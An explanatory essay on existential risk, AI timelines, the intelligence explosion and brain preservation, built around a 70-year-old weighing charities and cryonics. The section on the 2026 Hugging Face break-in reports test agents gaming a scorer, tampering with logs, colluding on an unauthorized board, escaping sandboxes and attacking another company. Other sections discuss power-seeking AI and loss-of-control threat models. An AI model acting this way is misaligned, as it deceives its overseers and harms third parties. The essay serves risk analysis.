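# Existential risk, a possible technological singularity and the welfare of future people, including those who choose to be preserved

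## The question and the ideas it needs

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its potential for a good future. Brain preservation means keeping a person's brain structurally intact after legal death, in the hope that someone will later be able to restore that person to conscious life. The two subjects have separate literatures, but they depend on many of the same unknowns, and one person can face all of them at once.

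Suppose a woman of 70 is revising her will. She wants to leave some money to charity, and is choosing between a fund that treats malaria and one that works to prevent engineered pandemics and AI disasters. She is also considering having her brain preserved. The prevention fund is the better choice only if the danger is large, money can reduce it, and the future it protects is worth having. Preservation makes sense only if civilisation lasts long enough to learn how to revive her, someone then does so, and she would want the life she wakes up to. Both decisions depend largely on whether civilisation gets through the next century or two, how advanced AI affects its chances, and how people will live afterwards.

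### Catastrophes, recoverable and permanent

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity, meaning whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are global, and recovery from the outcome is impossible. A world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years don't meet the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry lists permanent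 global totalitarianism as an existential outcome; it differs from the ten-year empire mostly in how long it lasts.

So the survival of the species is not enough. Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster, and only a "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops much further. In a "shriek", humanity produces technologically transformed successors, but they realise only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value. The woman of 70 could be revived into an existential catastrophe, because a civilisation might still have the skill to revive her after a shriek or a whimper.

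The probabilities in this field are estimates based on what people know at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb, which some of the people involved worried would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so, but he counts it as an existential risk of its day because nobody could then rule it out. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes two calculations about thermonuclear weapons, both made by able people, the second of which was badly wrong. In 1946, physicists correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the nitrogen in the air. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its lithium isotopes would stay inert.

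### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", while *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an older definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The comparison with the best humans is more useful because the argument for very fast change requires machines that outdo current AI researchers, who are already unusually good at AI research.

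The statistician I. J. Good made that argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any rapid, self-reinforcing progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before,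 and progress could then slow down as easily as speed up.

A technological singularity is a period of technological change too fast for ordinary forecasting, usually expected to result from an intelligence explosion. In the 1950s Stan Ulam paraphrased John von Neumann as saying that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge repeated the remark and tied the term to greater-than-human intelligence. He thought such intelligence could arise in four ways: through AI itself, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

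Vinge also made a stronger claim, that the singularity is a point at which we must throw away our models. If that were literally true, nobody could say anything about the value of a life after it, and the woman of 70 would have no basis for her decision. People disputed the claim early on. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), from an online debate that Vinge joined, discusses the analogy that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects, which would make trying to understand them hopeless. A weaker claim is enough for most purposes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the developments of 1925 to 2025, including penicillin, jet aircraft, the atomic bomb and the discovery of DNA's structure, are compressed into ten years. Change that fast would make trend lines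 unreliable and leave governments far behind, but some futures would still be more likely than others.

### Ambient risk and transition risk

Ambient risk is the background chance per year of existential catastrophe while present conditions last, so the cumulative risk grows the longer humanity waits to develop superintelligence. Transition risk is the chance of existential catastrophe from the transition to superintelligence. Humanity faces this risk once, whenever it makes the transition.

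The general distinction is known as state risk versus step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry illustrates state risk with asteroids. If nobody deflects them, a large one is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029, because it has had another year in which to strike. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the predicament to severe heart disease. The untreated patient runs a small risk every day, which accumulates over time, while an operation carries a large risk on a single day.

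Ambient risk can be expressed as a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the chance that civilisation survives to a given date as *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard rate added up over the time until then. The table below applies this to illustrative values: an ambient risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 10%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also uses 0.1% a year as an example, and the 10% keeps the arithmetic easy.

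| Years before the passage | Ambient risk run while waiting | Transition risk at the passage | Chance of coming through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 81% |
| 500 | 39% | 10% | 55% |

In practice neither ambient risk nor transition risk would stay fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural part of ambient risk below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. Nearly all the rest must come from human activity, and it changes with technology. In Nielsen's sketch, the great powers of 1900 could cause mayhem but could not threaten extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, at great expense, and by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. If the yearly hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, however small the hazard is. Safety research during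 the wait might lower transition risk, and a careless rush might raise it. A successful transition could also change ambient risk. Superintelligence could help people defend themselves, but it could also, as Nielsen fears, uncover dangerous technologies faster than institutions can respond.

A preserved person is unconscious while she waits, but she still faces the ambient risk of every year she spends in storage. If the transition comes before her revival, she faces the transition risk too.

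### What brain preservation is

Preservation keeps the brain's structure intact with cold, chemical fixation or both. Cryonics is the form that relies on cold. Revival would mean repairing the body or running a detailed emulation of the brain on a computer. Nobody has revived a preserved person. Song and Dever write in *Brain Freeze* (2025) that no complex organism has been revived after the full procedure, and that perhaps none ever will be. This admission is more credible because Song co-founded the preservation company Nectome and so has a stake in the field. Song and Dever do claim that good technique, under tightly controlled conditions, can preserve the information that makes a person who they are, if current neuroscience is right about where that information lies.

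Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, launched the idea in 1964 with his book *The Prospect of Immortality*. He thought preservation might become standard end-of-life care within five years. He also imagined "huge surgeon-machines" that would work for decades or centuries to restore frozen brains, so the hope of revival depended on very capable machines from the beginning, a year before Good's paper. The Cryonics Society of California preserved the first person, the psychology professor James Bedford, in 1967. The society relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration, but they generally stopped after a year or two. It folded, and everyone in its care except Bedford thawed before future technology could make any difference. Later organisations took payment in advance and covered their costs from the interest.

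### Two products

For humanity as a whole, the two things to estimate combine by multiplication:

expected welfare = chance of avoiding existential catastrophe × average value of the futures that follow

People who work on catastrophic risk often consider the chance of a successful future but not how valuable that future would be. Binder's model, for example, ignores the possibility that some successful futures might be much better than others, as a note to the model acknowledges. Ignoring this can reverse the ranking of two paths. On an illustrative scale where 100 is the best future within reach, a 90% chance of futures worth 20 on average has an expected value of 18, while a 60% chance of futures worth 50 has an expected value of 30, so the less safe path is better.

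The formula gives existential catastrophe a value of zero. That is reasonable for extinction, but a permanent tyranny full of suffering is worse than nothing, so the formula needs a separate negative term if such outcomes are likely enough to matter. The average value of the futures that avoid catastrophe could also be negative, in which case making them more likely lowers the expected value. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) points out that people whose ethics give most weight to suffering could regard humanity's survival and growth as bad if it added enough suffering. The result also depends on whose welfare is counted. Baum and his co-authors cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and think it plausible that total welfare is already below zero once those animals are included.

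For a preserved person the corresponding product is:

expected value of preservation = chance of revival × expected value of the revived life

Never waking up has a value of zero here, and the cost of the arrangement is subtracted separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of revival is 5%, that a good revived life is worth 50 to her, and that a terrible, inescapable one is worth −100. If 80% of revivals are good, the expected value of the revived life is 20, and preservation is worth 1. If only 60% are good, the expected value of the life is −10 and preservation is worth −0.5, so a higher chance of revival would lower the value of preservation further.

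Her product needs the average value of the futures in which somebody revives her, so it would be a mistake to reuse the average from humanity's product. The futures in which she is revived are not a random sample of those in which civilisation survives. They may lean towards kind and wealthy societies, which would take the trouble to revive her, or towards societies that have found a use for her.

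### Whose welfare counts

On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so creating additional people does not count. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices.

Suppose a virus makes everyone on Earth permanently infertile, but people otherwise live as long and as happily as they would have done. Humanity would be gone within about a century. On the impersonal view this is a disaster on the largest scale, provided later generations would have had good lives, because none of them will exist. On the person-affecting view nobody is worse off, because people who never exist can't lose anything. Real people would mind a great deal, and Baum and colleagues note that this gives even someone with a strict person-affecting view some reason to care about the long-term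 future. That reason is much weaker than the one the impersonal view provides. Extinction by a sudden war would be terrible on both views, but on the person-affecting view the only loss is to the people killed, which may be a minor part of the loss on the impersonal view. In a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom argued that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have an enormous expected value on many theories of value, though these have to be theories that count people who do not yet exist.

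The choice of view can also reverse advice about AI. Bostrom calculates that, if only existing people count, launching superintelligence at once would lengthen their average remaining life unless the chance of annihilation were above about 97%. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but treats it as one component of a more complicated ethics.

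For the woman of 70, the impersonal view strongly favours the prevention fund, if the fund works at all and the future is likely to be good. On the person-affecting view, whether the fund is better than malaria treatment depends on how much death and suffering each prevents among people who will exist anyway. Her decision about whether to be preserved makes the two views harder to separate. She exists now and may be alive in 2300 if preservation works, so somebody who cares only about existing people has at least one reason to care what 2300 is like.

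## Estimating the risk of existential catastrophe

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can measure the risk by counting past cases. Estimates have to use how long humanity has survived so far, guessed probabilities for each step leading to a catastrophe, or the judgement of people who have studied the danger. For engineered pandemics and AI, careful estimates using these methods have differed by a factor of ten or much more.

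### Building an estimate for each danger

Humanity's survival record is most useful for estimating the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, which have threatened our ancestors at a roughly constant rate. If the yearly chance of extinction is *p*, the chance of lasting two million years, about the age of the genus *Homo*, is *e*^(−2,000,000*p*). At one in 870,000 a year, the bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, that chance is only about 10%, and it is lower if the yearly risk is higher. A known weakness of this argument is that nobody is left to record the histories in which humans died out, so our survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

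The same arithmetic is nearly useless for nuclear weapons. They have existed for only 81 years, and surviving that long is evidence only against an annual risk above roughly one in 35. An alternative is a fault tree, which breaks the disaster into steps and multiplies the chance of each step given the ones before it. For example, a 20% chance of nuclear war this century, a 25% chance that such a war becomes a full exchange between great powers, and a 2% chance that a full exchange ends in extinction would give a total risk of 0.1%. Past crises and false alarms offer some evidence on the first two steps, but there is none on the last. If the true chance of that step is 0.1% rather than 2%, the total risk falls twentyfold. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord said that scientists know of no pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to human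 extinction.

A chain of estimates works better for climate change, because scientists have good evidence on two of the three links. Ord lists these as how much carbon we emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. Emissions are now heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range left about a one-in-six chance of more than 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. However, an EA Forum reply to *The Precipice Revisited* points out that the IPCC now also expects some kinds of harm at lower temperatures than it did before. Any estimate of the chance that extreme warming would lead to permanent collapse is still a guess.

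For an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, someone must be able to make the pathogen, it must be released or escape, and it must then overcome every defence. Ord thinks very few people want to cause such a catastrophe, but the number who could is growing as biotechnology gets easier, and laboratories have a worse record of accidental escapes than most people realise. But vaccines can now be developed faster. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, previously the fastest, took about four. The risk from mirror life is harder to estimate. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms, and a group of scientists warned in *Science* in 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise it. Nobody has made one, and any estimate would depend largely on forecasting policy, since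 the risk depends first on whether scientists decide to keep working towards one.

The best-known tree for AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Hadshar sets out its main steps in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Carlsmith considers AI systems that are capable and aware enough to plan how to gain power. He gives a 65% chance that such systems will be feasible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to deploy them. He gives a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. He then gives a 65% chance that some deployed systems will seek power and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Multiplying these probabilities gives 13.5%. Two further steps, a 40% chance that nearly everyone is permanently disempowered and a 95%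 chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, bring the result down to about 5%.

A tree lets a critic say which branch is wrong. But small disagreements multiply, so changing Carlsmith's first four figures to 80%, 90%, 60% and 80% raises his total from 5% to 13%. His tree also covers only one route to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces steps from hazard to harm for six AI dangers, including cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Adding up estimates for all six may count the same disaster twice, for example when an AI system that has escaped control makes a biological weapon.

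### Ord's figures and the forecasting tournament

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave the most often quoted estimates. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. Most of the remaining risk came from other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* records, he asked readers to take the numbers only as the right order of magnitude.

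In 2024 Toby Ord gave no new figures, but he thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He thought nuclear risk was higher because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big US–Russian arms treaty was due to lapse in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He called the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. He was partly reassured about AI because language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. He has since become less reassured, because developers now train them to be agents. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still puts the chance of existential catastrophe at roughly one in six.

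These are one person's judgements. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to collect forecasts from many people. Williams counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast alone at first, then in teams, and could win money for explanations their teammates found useful. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, FRI also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. That encourages effort, but people can predict the consensus well without forecasting the risks accurately.

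The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' figures by cause alongside Ord's. The last column below shows the superforecasters' extinction figure divided by their catastrophe figure, which roughly indicates how likely they think such a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

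| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe, 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
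| All causes | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The most common mistake with these figures is to quote a catastrophe number as an extinction number. This overstates the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk more than fivefold for AI and about fiftyfold for nuclear war. It also reverses the ranking of the two risks, since the superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Ord's column also covers more than extinction, because it includes survival under a permanent tyranny, so his 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% measure different risks. But their figures for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 330, and different definitions are unlikely to explain all of that.

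The AI experts estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 3% chance of extinction, far higher than the superforecasters' estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of argument. The experts' extinction estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, but the experts' estimate remained roughly ten times as high.

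Part of the gap may come from differences in who took part. Readers of FRI's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already take existential risk seriously are more likely to spend months forecasting it. The experts' forecasts are also not independent of Ord's estimate, so treating the two as independent evidence counts his estimate twice. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that some experts defended their forecasts by citing Ord's book, and that a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion.

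By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their views on extinction.

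The resolved questions undermine one likely reason for the superforecasters' low figures, that they expected AI to progress slowly, but do not show that the experts are right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Correcting for timing alone would raise their figure several times over but leave it well below the experts' 6% under the same condition.

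In a smaller study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. Karger reports that the concerned group initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Both groups thought AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive tasks by then. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity, their estimates were close, at 40% and 30%, which suggests they disagreed largely about timing. The result of the best short-term test they could find, due by 2030, would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

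People's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on the scale they are shown. FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 5%. When it showed the same people a list of rare events with their known odds, the median fell to one in 15 million. In a follow-up that left the rarest events off the list, several people picked the lowest number on it. As of 2024, FRI had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much a figure like 0.38% would change. Forecasters used to probabilities would presumably change their answers less than the public did, but even a tenfold drop would matter to someone choosing between charities.

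### Newer surveys

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger and less self-selected group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their mean estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 16.2%. The median was only 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. When the question was limited to such outcomes caused by humans failing to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The first question already covered those outcomes, so they can't be more likely, and at least some of the answers reflect the wording. Researchers who know how to build AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

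FRI's newest figures come from a survey of its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Under rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, so AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk. The panel gave no extinction figure. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that experts had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact during the previous nine months, so the rapid case deserves more weight than it would have had in 2022.

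*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). They judged each of the 24 more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The risks overlap and share causes, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent, which would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe at 5% each. "Catastrophic" here also falls well short of extinction.

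### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these surveys closed before the most important evidence of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies an unreleased research model as the main driver of the incident that followed.

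Three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research spent a combined six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents they investigated were being scored on hacking tasks in a test called ExploitGym. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, including by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. They exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

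According to early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

People also failed to notice or act on what the models were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (making AI systems pursue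 what their developers intend) as much as of security. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version of their report gives a start date of 26 June, which is still well after the behaviour began.

This incident is strong evidence about loss of control. A leading laboratory tried to contain its agents, but they got out and attacked another company without being told to, and this required no ill will. It is now harder to argue, as a sceptic could before July, that AI systems misbehave in contrived experiments but a competent laboratory would contain them. The agents' coordination also matters, because a safety plan that treats each agent separately can fail when hundreds of them share what they learn.

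The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in the incident shows that they could have killed large numbers of people or kept running against a determined effort to shut them down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity, though this is the company's own assessment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has set out what a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

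Carlsmith's tree lets us apply such evidence only to the steps it bears on. Suppose the incident persuades someone to raise Carlsmith's probability that safe systems would be much harder to build from 40% to 55%. The total rises from 5.1% to 7.1%. The later steps, from large-scale harm to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, stay the same because the incident is little evidence about them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A warning can also reduce the danger it reveals if laboratories and governments act on it, so the same event could reasonably raise one person's estimate and lower another's.

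### From a century to a year

Most of these estimates cover about a century, while decisions about waiting require a yearly figure. Ord's estimate of one in six leaves a 5/6 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe over the century. If the hazard is constant, the chance of avoiding it in any one year is (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.9982, so the yearly risk is about 0.18%. The chance of avoiding it for 50 years is the square root of 5/6, or about 91%.

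That conversion suits ambient risk, but if most AI risk is transition risk, it doesn't suit an estimate like Ord's, in which AI is the largest part. Spreading a one-off risk evenly over the century understates the danger in the few years around the transition and overstates it in other decades. If the AI part is a single 10% risk and the remainder is constant, the remainder must be about 7.4% a century, or 0.077% a year, for the century's total to stay at one in six. The table compares the even spread with two possible dates for the transition.

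| Chance of no existential catastrophe after | Risk spread evenly | Transition in year 10 | Transition in year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| 50 years | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| 100 years | 83% | 83% | 83% |

All three columns end at the same figure, but they imply different decisions along the way. Each extra year of waiting before the transition carries a 0.077% risk, which an even spread would overstate by a factor of more than two. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the 10% risk never arises.

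AI risk is probably a mixture of transition risk and ambient risk. A terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen in any year, before or after a transition, so that danger belongs with ambient risk. The FRI panel's answers roughly fit this mixture. In the rapid-progress case, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This implies about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1 afterwards, so the risk falls but does not disappear. If the woman of 70 expects to spend 50 years in storage, the chance that civilisation survives that long ranges from 87% to 96% on these illustrative figures, depending on the date of the transition. That range does not account for whether revival is possible.

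## Estimating the chance and effects of an intelligence explosion

When and how abruptly superintelligence arrives depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Recent models of Good's intelligence explosion compare how fast AI adds to research effort with how fast discoveries get harder to make.

### The feedback loop

The feedback loop begins when AI systems take over some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. This research produces training methods and model designs that get more out of the same chips. A laboratory can then run more AI systems as researchers, or more capable ones, on the hardware it already has, so the next round begins with more research effort. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each gain takes more effort than the last.

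The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research done per year. The laboratory has put in 100 units of effort so far, its first doubling takes a year, and it upgrades its AI workforce at the end of each round. The table shows three rounds for illustrative values of *r*.

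| Round | *r* = 2: effort needed | Effort per year | Time | *r* = 0.5: effort needed | Effort per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 12 months | 300 | 300 | 12 months |
| 2 | 59 | 83 | 8.5 months | 1,200 | 600 | 24 months |
| 3 | 83 | 166 | 6 months | 4,800 | 1,200 | 48 months |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and three doublings take a little over two years. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. When *r* is 0.5, three doublings take seven years. Software keeps improving in all three cases, but the doublings speed up only if *r* is above 1. If the *r* = 2 pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would happen within 41 months. That is impossible, so some limit has to stop it, and the size of the explosion depends on how far away that limit is.

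The example also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, although they may duplicate one another's experiments. If each doubling of software raised research output by only 41%, every round in the *r* = 2 case would take 12 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is roughly the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. In the 41% case, the elasticity of software with respect to effort is 2 and the elasticity of effort with respect to software is 0.5, so their product is 1, the threshold for acceleration.

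### How large a software explosion could be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the returns to software research and argue that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI can do all of AI research, even if chips don't improve. They don't estimate how far the acceleration would go.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden address that question in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. Their simulation has four main inputs: the speed-up when a laboratory first deploys fully automated researchers, the value of *r*, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly extra researchers working in parallel become less useful. They think there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance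 that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, when both software and computing power were improving. The simulated gains come from software alone, so any growth in computing power would add to them.

Both figures assume that full automation happens. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of full automation by 2035 should therefore put the chance that it happens and leads to the smaller explosion at 30%, and to the larger one at 10%. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent support.

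The estimate of how far software is from its limits is probably the weakest input. Davidson said in an online discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* that he had asked various people how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency and had others review the answers. He called the resulting estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a critic could fairly ask for a much wider range, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. Widening the range at the low end as well would make an early plateau more likely.

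### Compute, experiments, data and factories

AI researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs. If a tenth of the time needed to develop a model goes on work that extra research labour can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could make development at most ten times faster. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these could get faster too. That would shorten the wait if laboratories used the savings to finish sooner, but in the past they have usually used them for bigger runs. If the most informative experiments are always the largest, the waiting time may hardly fall.

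Data could be another limit. AI systems can practise on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, but learning to run a company or treat a patient requires slower feedback from the real world. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objects more broadly in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He calls the idea that AI will generate better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a reasonable objection to AI improving itself without people, but it is less persuasive against an acceleration in which people continue to supply the chips and the tests.

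In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software explosion from one in which AI also improves chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI expands chip production as well. The last two would probably start more gradually, but they could happen even if software progress plateaued. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries.

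### Evidence from 2026

For most of the year, the evidence came from AI companies' accounts of their own work. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, because people write more code when coding is easier.

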